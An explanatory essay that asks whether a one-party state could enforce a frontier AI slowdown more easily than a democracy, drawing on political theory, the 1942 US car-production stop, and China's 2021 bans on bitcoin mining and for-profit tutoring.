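# Does centralized state control make a frontier AI slowdown easier to enforce?

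## What a frontier AI slowdown requires of a state

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Some researchers and politicians want governments to slow it because they fear that people will misuse the models, that developers will lose control of them, or that the technology will change societies faster than they can adapt. A slowdown is any enforced reduction in the pace of frontier AI. A halt, the extreme case, is a complete stop to a named activity for a fixed or indefinite period.

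State control and autocracy need not go together. State control is power over firms, meaning the ability to order a company to stop and enforce the order. Autocracy is freedom from outside accountability, meaning the checks that courts, the press, legislatures, whistleblowers and voters place on governments and companies. A government can have a great deal of power over firms and still answer to judges and voters. The common view that an authoritarian or strongly interventionist state could enforce a slowdown more easily than a market democracy combines these two properties.

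### Releases, training runs and research

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, a developer adjusts these parameters by running data through the model on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips and data-centre capacity are called compute. Anthropic is one of the leading American developers, and its essay on rivalry with China, *2028* (2026), attributes most past gains in AI capability to the use of more compute. Developers also need compute to serve customers and to run experiments that lead to better training methods. A government could intervene when a company releases a model, when it trains one, or when its staff do the research that comes before training.

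A halt on model releases is the easiest kind of slowdown to verify, because anyone with an internet connection can check whether a model is available. The regulator also deals with only a few companies, which have offices, bank accounts and customers to lose. The US government's June 2026 order suspending Anthropic's models applied at the release stage, as do China's filing requirements for public AI services. But a developer barred from selling a model may still use it in-house, and Anthropic expects frontier models to do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. An order also has to come before a company publishes an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and the copies can't be recalled.

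To stop large training runs, a government would set a threshold, probably counted in computing operations, and forbid anyone to train above it without permission. Enforcement can rely on physical infrastructure, because few firms make the best chips and inspectors can find a large data centre by its land, cooling and heavy grid connection. But inspectors cannot tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so they also need access to operators' records or monitoring on the chips themselves. The threshold also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

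The United States already limits Chinese developers' access to compute through export controls on chips. Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter controls and competes with Chinese labs, says the controls have held those labs back, though they still get chips through loopholes. If this account is right, a market democracy has managed to restrict access to the key input to frontier AI abroad, though imperfectly.

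Research is the hardest of the three to police. Researchers can sketch an idea for a more efficient training method on a whiteboard, and a small team can test an early version on a modest number of chips. Regulators would have to read internal documents, interview staff, license some lines of work and forbid others, and get reports from employees who see a breach. A cap on compute would help somewhat, since Anthropic says the search for better algorithms takes a lot of compute, but it would not stop researchers from coming up with new ideas.

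### Six steps

Whichever activity a government wants to restrain, it has to get through the same sequence.

1. Noticing the danger. Somebody close to the models has to recognise a problem, and the news has to reach a person with the power to act. The state needs competent testers, access to unreleased models, and engineers who do not fear for their careers when they report bad results.
2. Deciding to act. Leaders have to accept a certain cost now, in revenue and perhaps in ground lost to a foreign rival, against a harm that experts still dispute.
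3. Giving the order. The government needs the authority to issue it and enough technical knowledge to say which models, how much compute or which experiments it covers.
4. Getting compliance. The order has to reach every developer, data-centre operator and chip seller, including those with friends in provincial government and those with servers abroad.
5. Keeping the halt up. Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the reward for cheating grows each year, while the original alarm fades and companies press for exemptions.
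6. Being believed abroad. A rival that suspects a secret programme has a reason to start its own. The halting state needs to offer verification, the means by which other governments can check that it is keeping to the limit.

Strength at one step does not make up for failure at another. The power to close a laboratory in an afternoon is of little use to a government that doesn't know the laboratory is dangerous. How much each step matters also depends on what is being restricted. Foreigners could check a freeze on releases fairly well online, but they would have to take a promise to stop research on trust, because they cannot enter the buildings where it happens.

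### The argument for the centralized state

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the legislative status quo. The US constitution creates three: the president, the House and the Senate. When veto players are many, hold views far apart and are each internally united, there are few alternatives that all of them prefer to existing law. Tsebelis calls the resulting impossibility of moving far from current law "policy stability". Where the status quo is fast AI development under light regulation, policy stability favours the developers. On this theory, a ruling party whose top leadership is the only veto player could change course quickly.

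A one-party leadership has other advantages. It can instruct regulators, banks and power companies in the same week and draft the law afterwards. It can detain managers, bar them from travel or have them replaced, and it controls much of the capital and many of the licences their companies depend on. A Chinese developer has little prospect of winning in court against a priority of the central leadership, whereas an American developer can ask a judge to suspend an order within days. Leaders who face no election can also, in principle, accept years of lost revenue for a distant benefit.

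People who make this claim in online debates about AI risk often say that American companies may do what they like until the government bans it, whereas Chinese companies know that the state might close them or jail their managers. They also expect a party that does not depend on profit to be more willing to intervene. Some add that a ruling group that guards its power jealously has its own reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, so even someone who thinks very badly of the Chinese Communist Party can expect it to slow AI development.

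Tsebelis's account supports this less than it appears to. He writes that countries with a single veto player *may* have unstable policy, because their institutions allow change but don't make leaders want it. His examples are Britain and Greece, both democracies. His logic applies to the fifth step as much as to the third. A leadership that can impose a halt without anyone else's agreement can lift it the same way. An American statute limiting AI would be hard to pass, but repealing it would require the agreement of the same three veto players.

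### The argument against

Regime security, the ruling group's interest in staying in power, is different from public safety. It gives leaders a reason to stop an AI system that threatens their rule and to speed up one that helps with surveillance, growth or war. Early on, the same model may appear to do both. Anthropic, which is not a neutral source, describes the Chinese leadership as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and reports that the state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. A government that plans for the long term can also plan to win a race, so long horizons don't settle whether it would slow down.

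Secrecy does the most harm at the first step, recognizing a danger. If a state punishes people for raising concerns publicly, a worried engineer has to report them through managers whose prospects depend on good news. According to a count cited by Anthropic, only three of thirteen leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The labs may well tell their regulators more than they publish, but outside researchers cannot find errors in tests they have not seen.

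Enforcing a slowdown also depends on how far the centre controls its own apparatus. Brødsgaard, a scholar of Chinese politics, traces the term "fragmented authoritarianism" to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. Lieberthal and Lampton (1992) set out the model and its limits in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*. Below the very top of the Chinese system, authority is split among ministries and localities. A project often needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which can command the others, so they bargain and each has an effective veto. Local officials can also keep information from reaching the centre and weaken the instructions it sends down.

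Under this model, a slowdown may be hard to enforce wherever AI companies have become national champions, firms that the state backs because it wants the country to succeed in a strategic industry. Several such firms compete with one another, and each can seek support from a ministry or city government that wants its taxes and prestige. The bargaining that Lieberthal and Lampton describe was heaviest in economic policy, where tangible resources were at stake, as chips, subsidies and data centres would be in a slowdown.

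The same volume also contains considerable evidence for the other side. Its contributors found that no institutional rule seriously limited what the top leaders could decide, and that bargaining was much weaker outside the economic bureaucracies. Middle-ranking officials tended to carry out policies that were clear, detailed and consistent with their other duties, and treated flexible ones as no policy at all. Any sign of hesitation or disunity among the leaders further weakened obedience. A united leadership that banned training runs above a stated size would therefore probably get much better compliance than one that asked companies to develop AI prudently.

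The model is based on research from the 1980s, before Xi Jinping began recentralizing authority. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021), from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JFIR, examines how far policymaking under Xi has departed from the model, using the programme to fuse civilian and military industry as its case.

The lack of outside accountability matters most in the later steps. If a ministry quietly exempts a favoured company, no opposition party will ask about it and no newspaper is free to investigate. Foreign governments know this, so they will trust an announced halt less.

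### Despotic and infrastructural power

Much of the disagreement comes from using the phrase "a strong state" for two different abilities, which Mann (1984) distinguishes in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions a state elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with a "Red Queen", a ruler who can order anyone's head off and be obeyed at once, provided the person is at hand. A Roman emperor had enormous despotic power but could do little about a village far from his officials. A modern tax office can assess almost everybody's income at source, though it has none of the emperor's freedom to act without negotiation.

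Mann classed capitalist democracies as weak in despotic power and strong in infrastructural power, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as strong in both. He remarked in passing, without measurements, that the two dictatorships had probably given up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If he was right, rulers who can act without negotiating lose some of the willing cooperation they need to carry out their orders.

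In a slowdown, despotic power should help most with deciding on a halt and ordering it, and infrastructural power with getting compliance and maintaining the halt. Neither helps much with noticing the danger or being believed by other countries. Mann also identifies a more specific democratic weakness than gridlock. He argued that democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones, at least by historical standards. AI developers and their chip suppliers are among the richest and best-connected firms in the American economy, so a democratic government that can enforce a limit may still find it hard to adopt one.

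### The American car stop of 1942

The United States, a democracy, used command powers over a leading industry when it ended civilian car production in early 1942. The War Production Board's *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942) lists the steps. Restrictions on output began in September 1941 and tightened through the autumn. The government froze sales of new cars on 1 January 1942. On 20 January the board, which President Roosevelt had created four days earlier, banned production from 1 February until further notice. The board's chairman, Donald Nelson, applied the ban to cars and light trucks for civilian, military and export use, "regardless of existing contracts", according to a newspaper report of the time, *War Industries*.

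The companies obeyed, though production ran slightly past the deadline. Packard built its last 1942 car on 9 February, according to MotorCities, a heritage organisation in Michigan. *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, a history written for teachers, dates the end of all production to 22 February, less than five weeks after the order. The halt lasted until October 1945. A stockpile of 520,000 vehicles, rationed to essential drivers, partly eased the shortage, though only 30,000 remained by April 1944. The board also controlled design work. When it let Ford, Chrysler and others begin work on experimental models in the autumn of 1944, it limited the staff to planning engineers and technicians and capped the labour and materials they could use.

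In January 1942 the president could act alone, without a new law, because the veto players had consented in advance when Congress gave him power over industrial priorities. A democracy can thus gain some of the speed that Tsebelis's theory predicts for single-leader systems if its legislature delegates power before the emergency.

The delay came earlier, when car executives resisted converting their plants to war work while civilian demand was high, according to EBSCO's reference article on the industry. Nelson told trade-press editors in February 1942, in remarks printed in the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942), that the country had wasted "golden months" because managers feared being left with too much capacity after the war. He also warned that the government could do only a small part of the conversion itself and would fail if industry left the job to Washington. The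 state needed despotic power, of a temporary and lawful kind, to order an end to car production, but it also needed the owners' help to get tanks and aircraft out of the same factories. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later reply to Mann, similarly describes how infrastructural power can serve despotic ends in wartime, while firms can use the same channels to contest what the state wants.

Regulators of AI would have only some of the advantages that regulators had in 1942. Car plants were easy to watch, the attack on Pearl Harbor had settled the argument about danger, and military contracts replaced the lost sales. An AI developer barred from training could use its chips to serve customers with existing models, which would soften the loss roughly as military contracts did, but would also make secret training harder to spot. A state slowing AI might also have to convince rival states that the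 slowdown was real, which the United States did not have to do with Germany or Japan when it stopped making cars.

### Why China and the Soviet Union

Most of the evidence on whether centralized control makes a slowdown easier to enforce comes from China and the Soviet Union. China is the only one-party state with developers near the AI frontier, and its government has recently shut down or restricted whole industries in public view. The Soviet Union ran dangerous technologies on a large scale under tight secrecy, and after it collapsed, outsiders gained access to the kinds of documents and witnesses that existing autocracies withhold.

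The Soviet Union and China, both communist party-states, do not represent all autocracies. Monarchies, military governments and personal dictatorships differ from them in administrative reach, and few have a party organisation inside companies. The two also differ from each other, since the state owned Soviet enterprises, whereas many Chinese AI developers are private firms with investors to satisfy. Outsiders' knowledge of both countries is uneven. Lieberthal and Lampton noted that foreign scholars had good access to China's economic bureaucracies, almost none to its civilian security organs, and no systematic access to officials of ministerial rank or above. Spectacular crackdowns and disasters leave records, but a danger that an official noticed early and quietly removed may leave none, so the known cases probably exaggerate both how forcefully these states act and how often they miss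 dangers.

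## China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining had more in common physically with AI training than any other industry the Chinese government has publicly closed. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Miners keep its ledger by running computers that guess numbers until one satisfies a mathematical condition, and the miner who finds it first earns new coins. Hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and for a country or the whole network it is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), or quintillions of guesses per second. A mine is a building with racks of specialised chips and a large power connection, so a government can stop it by cutting the electricity, as it might stop a training run.

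### Four weeks from signal to power cut

In March 2021, Inner Mongolia's economic planning agency, the Development and Reform Commission, set out to end all cryptocurrency mining in the region by the end of April to meet energy targets, according to China Banking News' *Inner Mongolia Steps up Crack Down on Cryptocurrency Mining*. The central government followed on 21 May, when the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee, meeting under Vice-Premier Liu He, issued a call to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". In the official summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), this call takes up half a sentence in a long list of financial tasks, with no deadline, penalty or responsible agency.

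Local officials set the specific measures. On 25 May Inner Mongolia's planners proposed closing mining businesses and revoking the telecommunications licences of internet companies that mined, according to Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021). On 9 June Qinghai's government halted all mining in the province, according to Sixth Tone. That day Changji prefecture in Xinjiang gave officials at the Zhundong industrial park until 2 p.m. to shut the mines there, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021).

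Sichuan followed on Friday 18 June, when its planning commission and energy bureau ordered 26 suspected mines to close by Sunday. Shen and John (2021), who saw the notice for Reuters, noted that most mines in Sichuan ran on hydropower, so coal could not be the only objection. The South China Morning Post reported that the provincial branch of State Grid, the state-owned utility, was to cut the mines' power, while the planning commission supervised it and reported daily on electricity use. *Bitcoin dips sharply as China broadens ban*, published by DW, reported that the province also told local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation" for mines missing from the list. This was campaign-style enforcement, a short, intense drive by the whole state apparatus against one target, which Chinese officials also use against pollution.

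Most miners belong to pools, groups that combine their computing power and share the rewards. Within a day of the Sichuan order, three of the five largest pools lost between 10% and 22% of their hashrate, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021). This was four weeks after Liu's meeting. American car makers took about as long to stop production in 1942 after the War Production Board ordered them to.

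The danger was also easy to notice. Bloomberg's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021) attributes the ban partly to officials' conclusion that bitcoin mines were driving up demand for coal, which encouraged illegal and deadly coal extraction and threatened Xi Jinping's climate goals. Planners could see this problem in electricity figures the state already collected, without needing a worried engineer to report it.

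The crackdown was less orderly than its result suggests. In mid-June, several news outlets reported that Yunnan had banned mining, then retracted the story after deciding that the notice behind it was fake (Barrett, 2021, *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining*). For a few days, miners in Yunnan, which had about 5% of the world's hashrate, could not be sure what the rule was.

The comprehensive national rule came last, on 24 September, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, published a notice issued jointly with ten other bodies. The agencies banned new mines, told power companies not to supply miners, and cut off public funding. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), they also made the ban on new mines a criterion for assessing local governments' energy saving. This gave local officials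 a career reason to obey. Existing mines were to close in stages, and Sichuan added a surcharge of 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the normal commercial price. Courts then refused to enforce mining contracts, so miners cheated by suppliers had little legal recourse.

The sequence supports one part of the argument for centralized control, that the state can act first and write the rules afterwards. But much work remained after the power cuts. In November 2021 the NDRC said it would focus on industrial-scale mining and on mining by state-owned entities (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). Evidently some parts of the state had kept mining, or the NDRC had reason to suspect they had. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told data-centre operators to inspect their own sites and sign pledges not to mine (*关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知*,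 2022). Operators who broke the pledge faced higher power prices and a mark on their official credit record.

### Why the reported share fell to zero

Most accounts of the ban rely on data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group that maps mining by country. China's share of world hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the crackdown, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). It was 34.3% in June 2021, zero in July and August, and 22.3% in September. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) treats this series as physically implausible. In January 2022, China's share was 21.1%.

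The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few cooperating mining pools locate miners by their internet addresses, add up the hashrate by country, and send Cambridge the totals. These pools cover between 32% and 38% of the network, and Cambridge assumes that the rest is distributed in the same way. Because the pools rely on internet addresses, a miner in China who connects through a virtual private network or another relay abroad is counted as foreign. Few miners normally do this, since the detour slows the connection and reduces their income, but miners who risk a police raid have good reason to accept the loss.

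The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) concludes that many Chinese miners probably kept operating behind foreign relays during the summer of 2021 and grew more confident by September. Its figures roughly support this. Between August and September, the whole network grew from about 121 to 137 EH/s, while China's reported hashrate rose from zero to 30.5 EH/s. Nobody could have found or built hidden sites for that much capacity in a month. The hashrate reported outside China must also have fallen by about 14 EH/s, even though miners were plugging in relocated machines abroad. Some of the hashrate that pools recorded as foreign in August was therefore almost certainly Chinese.

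The network's total hashrate shows that miners did shut down. Anyone can estimate it from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, and a relay cannot disguise a machine that is switched off. The total fell 38% in June, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Rauchs took a 20% rebound over July and August as a sign that some Chinese machines were running again overseas. Given the September figures, part of that rebound may have come from machines that never left China.

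### Where the machines went

Many miners left China after the ban. The American share of world hashrate rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%, though relays inflate some foreign shares. By 21 December, the network's hashrate had almost returned to its level from before the ban. Many miners were used to moving, because before the crackdown they had hauled their machines each year from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. During the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%.

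China's government was worried about its own coal use and financial system, so it could accept losing bitcoin mines to Texas or Kazakhstan. A government that feared a dangerous AI model would gain much less by driving its developers abroad, since the model could do harm from anywhere. Host countries may tighten their rules too, but for their own reasons and on their own schedule. Kazakhstan, for example, raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered miners after power shortages.

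### The return

By October 2025 China had 14.1% of world hashrate, about 145 EH/s, making it the third-largest mining country, according to the *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) from Hashrate Index, which is run by the mining-services company Luxor. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) cited the same share and described the return as a quiet comeback from zero. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) argues that mining never entirely left, which is probably closer to the truth.

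Miners told Reuters that they can buy electricity cheaply in Xinjiang because the region produces more than it can send elsewhere. A source at a machine maker said that cash-strapped local governments had overinvested in data centres and now had spare computing capacity. Sales figures support these accounts. Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. Although the state banned the use of the machines for mining, Canaan noted that developing, making and selling them remains legal in China.

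Local governments had reasons to tolerate mining, which earns income from electricity that could not otherwise be sold and brings paying tenants to empty data centres. Before the ban, some mining companies had posed as data centres to get cheap land, power and tax breaks, and Inner Mongolia had set up a public reporting platform partly to catch them. In Xinjiang, officials appear to have tolerated mines whose owners kept quiet, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown*. The national rule had not changed, and the central bank and other agencies restated the 2021 prohibitions in late 2025, according to the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*.

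Lieberthal and Lampton's contributors found that middle-ranking officials tend to carry out clear, detailed orders. The orders of June 2021 fit this pattern, since they named sites and set deadlines, and they worked at once. But they did not remove the local interest in mining, which four years later had outlasted much of the pressure from above.

In December 2025, the size of a new drive against mining in Xinjiang was disputed. Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chairman of Canaan, posted that about 100 EH/s had gone offline and at least 400,000 machines had shut down. TheEnergyMag compared mining pools and found that hashrate had fallen most steeply at two that mainly serve North America, where a cold snap had forced miners to cut their power use. Within days the pools' combined hashrate was only about 20 EH/s below its earlier level, and one pool of Chinese origin stayed down by roughly that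 amount.

Luxor's next estimate supports the lower figure. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China at about 125 EH/s in January, 20 EH/s less than in October, but repeats the count of 400,000 machines. The drop and the count could both be right only if the machines were old and slow, averaging 50 terahashes (trillions of guesses) per second each, or if most of them were soon switched back on. TheEnergyMag considers it plausible that some miners switched off for the inspections and then quietly resumed.

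By June 2026 China's hashrate had fallen to about 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the network, according to Philpot's third-quarter update (2026). He mentions continuing enforcement in Xinjiang, but the low price of bitcoin had also led miners everywhere to switch off old machines. Between January and June, hashrate fell by 8% in China and by about 12% worldwide. The crackdown's effect is visible in the figures for one quarter, when China's hashrate fell while the network's grew, but it is hard to detect after that.

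### What "the ban worked" can mean

Shares alone don't show how much mining takes place, because the whole network has grown about sevenfold since early 2021. Converting them to hashrate requires the network's total. Cambridge put American hashrate in January 2021 at 15.74 EH/s, or 10.55% of the world's, which implies a total of about 149 EH/s (15.74 ÷ 0.1055). If the total was the same in April, China's 46% share was about 69 EH/s. The later rows use the same method or come directly from Cambridge and Luxor, which compile their estimates separately.

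| Date | China's share | World hashrate (EH/s) | China's hashrate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | about 149 (January) | about 69 |
| June 2021 | 34.3% | about 120 | about 41 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | about 137 | about 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 188 | about 40 |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | about 1,030 | about 145 |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | about 940 | about 115 |

By these figures, China's hashrate in October 2025 was about twice its level before the ban, though its share of global mining had fallen by more than two-thirds. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so doubling the hashrate does not require twice as many machines or twice as much power.

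TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) cites preliminary Cambridge figures that put the network's consumption in December 2025 at an annual rate of 190 terawatt-hours, or a constant draw of 21.7 gigawatts. At a hashrate of about 1,066 EH/s, that is about 20 joules per terahash. Cambridge's revised estimate for 2021 is 89 terawatt-hours, or 10.2 gigawatts. The network mostly ran at between 120 and 190 EH/s that year, so it needed roughly 53 to 85 joules per terahash, with 70 as a reasonable middle value.

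Chinese mines would then have drawn about 4.8 gigawatts before the ban (69 EH/s at 70 joules per terahash) and about 2.9 gigawatts in October 2025 (145 EH/s at 20), a fall of about 40%, or between 20% and 50% across the range for 2021. The estimate assumes that Chinese miners use machines of average efficiency. But cheap power makes old, less efficient machines worth running, and if the hidden mines averaged 33 joules per terahash, they would draw about as much power as Chinese mines did before the ban.

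The ban closed the large, visible mines within weeks and probably reduced the electricity that mining used in China, which was one of the officials' aims. China still had at least as much mining computation afterward as before, though very likely far less than it would have had without the ban. At its old share, China would have had about 475 EH/s in October 2025, but that share was already falling and would probably have kept falling. The ban was meant to halt mining, but over four years it only slowed its growth. For AI, the amount of computation matters more than the electricity, and a ban with similar results would not have held the industry's computation at its starting level.

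### How AI training differs from mining

A frontier training site is easier to close than the mines that survived the ban. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can split a large mine among many sheds, some of them on off-grid power, and lose little. The chips in a frontier training run exchange data constantly, which pushes developers towards large sites with fast networks. According to TheEnergyMag, AI servers also need better cooling and steadier power than mining machines, which run in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions. A miner who switches off for an inspection loses a few hours' income, whereas idle AI chips tie up far more capital. However, a team could run small research experiments in the kind of scattered sites where miners hid.

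Frontier AI developers would also be easier to find than bitcoin miners. Sichuan began with 26 suspected mining sites and then had to search for others, while only a few well-known companies can train a frontier model. But this concentration would make it harder for the state to decide on a slowdown, because these companies, as national champions, would have defenders inside the state. By contrast, the NDRC could describe bitcoin mining as a drain on energy that contributed little to the economy, and no ministry had staked its plans on it.

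An AI data centre is much harder to move than the mining machines that trucks carried from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year, but a developer can move its work abroad without moving the data centre. Staff can fly out, a copy of the model's parameters can be sent across a border, and the company can rent chips in another country. China's mining ban pushed hardware abroad over several months, and a ban on AI training could push out knowledge and models much faster unless the government also controlled travel, data transfers and foreign cloud contracts.

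The mining ban's biggest enforcement advantage over an AI slowdown is that mining is easier to observe. Mining chips have almost no other use, so an inspector who finds them knows what they are for. AI chips can serve customers as well as train models, so an inspector could not be as sure. Outsiders could also track the bitcoin network's total hashrate, which fell in June 2021 and which Chinese officials could not falsify. AI training produces no comparable public figure, so foreign governments would have to look for the data centres.

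## China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring

On 24 July 2021, two months after Liu He's committee called for action against bitcoin mining, China's leaders ordered a ban on for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Private companies taught these subjects to children outside school hours, largely to prepare them for competitive entrance exams. The industry was much larger than bitcoin mining. It was worth about $100 billion, and its three largest companies employed more than 170,000 people, according to a late-2024 Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times. Few households cared whether bitcoin mines stayed open, but many parents believed their children would fall behind without tutoring. The ban therefore tests whether a centralized state can stop an activity that the public still wants.

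### The order

Officials call the policy "double reduction" because it aimed to cut homework and tutoring. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued it as the *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021). It took effect the day it came out, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *China Releases "Double Reduction" Policy in Education Sector* (2021).

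The order covered academic subjects in grades 1 to 9, the years of compulsory schooling. Local authorities had to re-register existing tutoring companies as non-profits and stop licensing new ones. Online companies had to apply for approval again. Companies could no longer raise money on the stock market, accept foreign capital, advertise, or teach academic subjects at weekends or in school holidays. Arts and sports classes remained legal, and companies teaching senior high school pupils could still make a profit.

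The two offices also divided enforcement among agencies. Civil affairs departments handled registration, market regulators policed fees and advertising, and financial regulators dealt with prepaid fees and stock listings. Each province had to set up a special team, a timetable and a reporting hotline, and officials who failed to act would be held to account. This was again campaign-style enforcement, but the detailed national rules came first, whereas in the mining ban they came last.

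The order set no deadline for companies to convert, but they moved quickly. TAL Education, one of the largest, stopped teaching academic subjects to grades 1 to 9 in mainland China by the end of 2021, and its revenue fell 76.8% in the following financial year. Within a year of the order, the number of registered tutoring institutions fell by more than 90%, according to education ministry figures cited by Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*. They note that Chinese agencies had tried to lighten children's workload since 1988, with little success, partly because earlier rules were vague and hard to monitor. The contrast fits Lieberthal and Lampton's finding that officials carry out specific orders and neglect flexible ones.

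### Damage beyond the target

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Biting the hand that teaches*, measured the damage to companies using two national datasets, of online job postings and company registrations. The ban applied in every city, so they used a difference-in-differences design to compare how much cities with more and fewer school-age children changed over the same period. Cities with more children had larger tutoring markets to lose, so a steeper fall there points to the ban as the cause.

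Within four months of the ban, job postings by tutoring-related companies fell by 89%, new registrations halved and closures tripled. Cities with 10,000 more children lost about 50 more education-related job openings a month. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the country lost 3 million job openings in four months, which is not a count of dismissed staff, and at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax over 18 months. These national totals are rougher than the comparisons between cities because they assume that losses rise in proportion to the number of children. The whole sector had employed more than 10 million people, according to Cai's *Dreams die young for China's private tutors* (2021).

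Companies teaching arts and sports suffered too, although the government wanted children to do more of both. The estimated damage roughly doubles when they are counted along with academic tutoring companies. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the additional damage to shared ownership, since many entrepreneurs ran both kinds of business. An owner who lost the income from mathematics classes presumably had less money to keep a dance school open.

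The effects of an AI ban could spread in a similar way. Some companies that train frontier models also run cloud services, search engines or scientific software, and fund the training and these products from the same accounts. A government that ordered such a company to stop training could damage products it wanted to keep, and each damaged product would give some ministry or city a reason to ask for an exemption. A narrower order would do less harm, but officials would need to understand the company's work well enough to separate the forbidden part from the rest.

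### Did children have fewer lessons?

The best evidence that tutoring fell is a household survey by the China Institute for Educational Finance Research at Peking University. *减负政策的短期效果评估* (Wei Yi, 2024), a short-term evaluation of the policy, reports that the share of school pupils receiving academic tutoring fell from 36.1% in 2017 to 16.5% in 2022 and 13.5% in 2023, after adjusting the sample to match the population. The unadjusted figures below cover every round of the survey. The last column is average spending divided by the share of pupils who had tutoring.

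| Survey round | Pupils with academic tutoring | Average spending, all pupils (yuan) | Spending per tutored pupil (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38.0% | 2,256 | about 5,900 |
| 2019 | 24.3% | 2,022 | about 8,300 |
| July–September 2021 | 24.3% | 2,454 | about 10,100 |
| June–September 2022 | 17.4% | 1,508 | about 8,700 |
| 2023 | 13.7% | 1,625 | about 11,900 |

More than half of the fall since 2017 happened before the ban, during an earlier and milder government campaign against tutoring companies. COVID-19 split the 2021 survey round in two, which let Wei compare families interviewed just before the ban took hold with families interviewed a year later. Using two methods, Wei estimates that the ban lowered participation by 8.1 or 6.2 percentage points. That is a fall of between a quarter and a third from the 2021 level, while the number of registered companies fell by more than 90%.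 Participation may have fallen more among younger pupils, because Wei's sample includes senior high schools, which the order barely affected.

Both estimates assume that without the ban, families would have bought as much tutoring in 2022 as in 2021. Lockdowns in 2022 make this doubtful. But participation kept falling in 2023, after the lockdowns ended, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

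The ban also affected families unequally. Wei found a significant fall only among families between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income, and none among the richest fifth. The survey data do not distinguish legal from illegal lessons. Wei infers that rich families still had the money and contacts to find tutors, and cites other studies in which part of the demand moved underground and prices rose. Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024) also describes high-income families paying for expensive underground lessons. Tutors who had taught large classes switched to small groups or individual pupils to avoid detection, and one Shanghai mother told Bloomberg that the price of her son's mathematics lessons had nearly doubled to 300 yuan (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

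Liu and colleagues went further and concluded that the policy increased tutoring. In an online survey that began in October 2023, 10,120 mothers recalled their children's tutoring in each year since 2019. To measure enforcement, the researchers counted official documents and news articles in each city that mentioned undercover visits, blacklists, inspections, violations or public disclosures related to the policy. They compared changes in tutoring between cities with many such mentions and cities with few.

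Enrolment in tutoring rose by 2 to 6.6 percentage points more in cities with heavier enforcement than in those with lighter enforcement, and spending rose by 18% to 62% more. Most of the extra enrolment was in individual lessons, which inspectors find hard to detect. The effect on enrolment shrank at the highest levels of enforcement, perhaps because tutors became scarce. Children from the poorest quarter of households got no extra tutoring, and their class rankings fell.

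The two studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Wei compares the country before and after the ban, while Liu and colleagues compare strict cities with lax ones, which removes any change common to all cities. If the ban reduced tutoring everywhere, but by less in the strict cities, both results could be correct. Liu and colleagues would then have shown only that stricter enforcement did not help, not that the ban increased tutoring nationwide.

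The samples also differ. Liu and colleagues surveyed mostly urban internet users, who were more educated than average and had to recall four years back. Families may also have been more willing to admit to illegal lessons on an online form than to an interviewer. If so, Wei's figures overstate the fall in tutoring, much as miners' use of foreign relays made the fall in Chinese mining look larger than it was.

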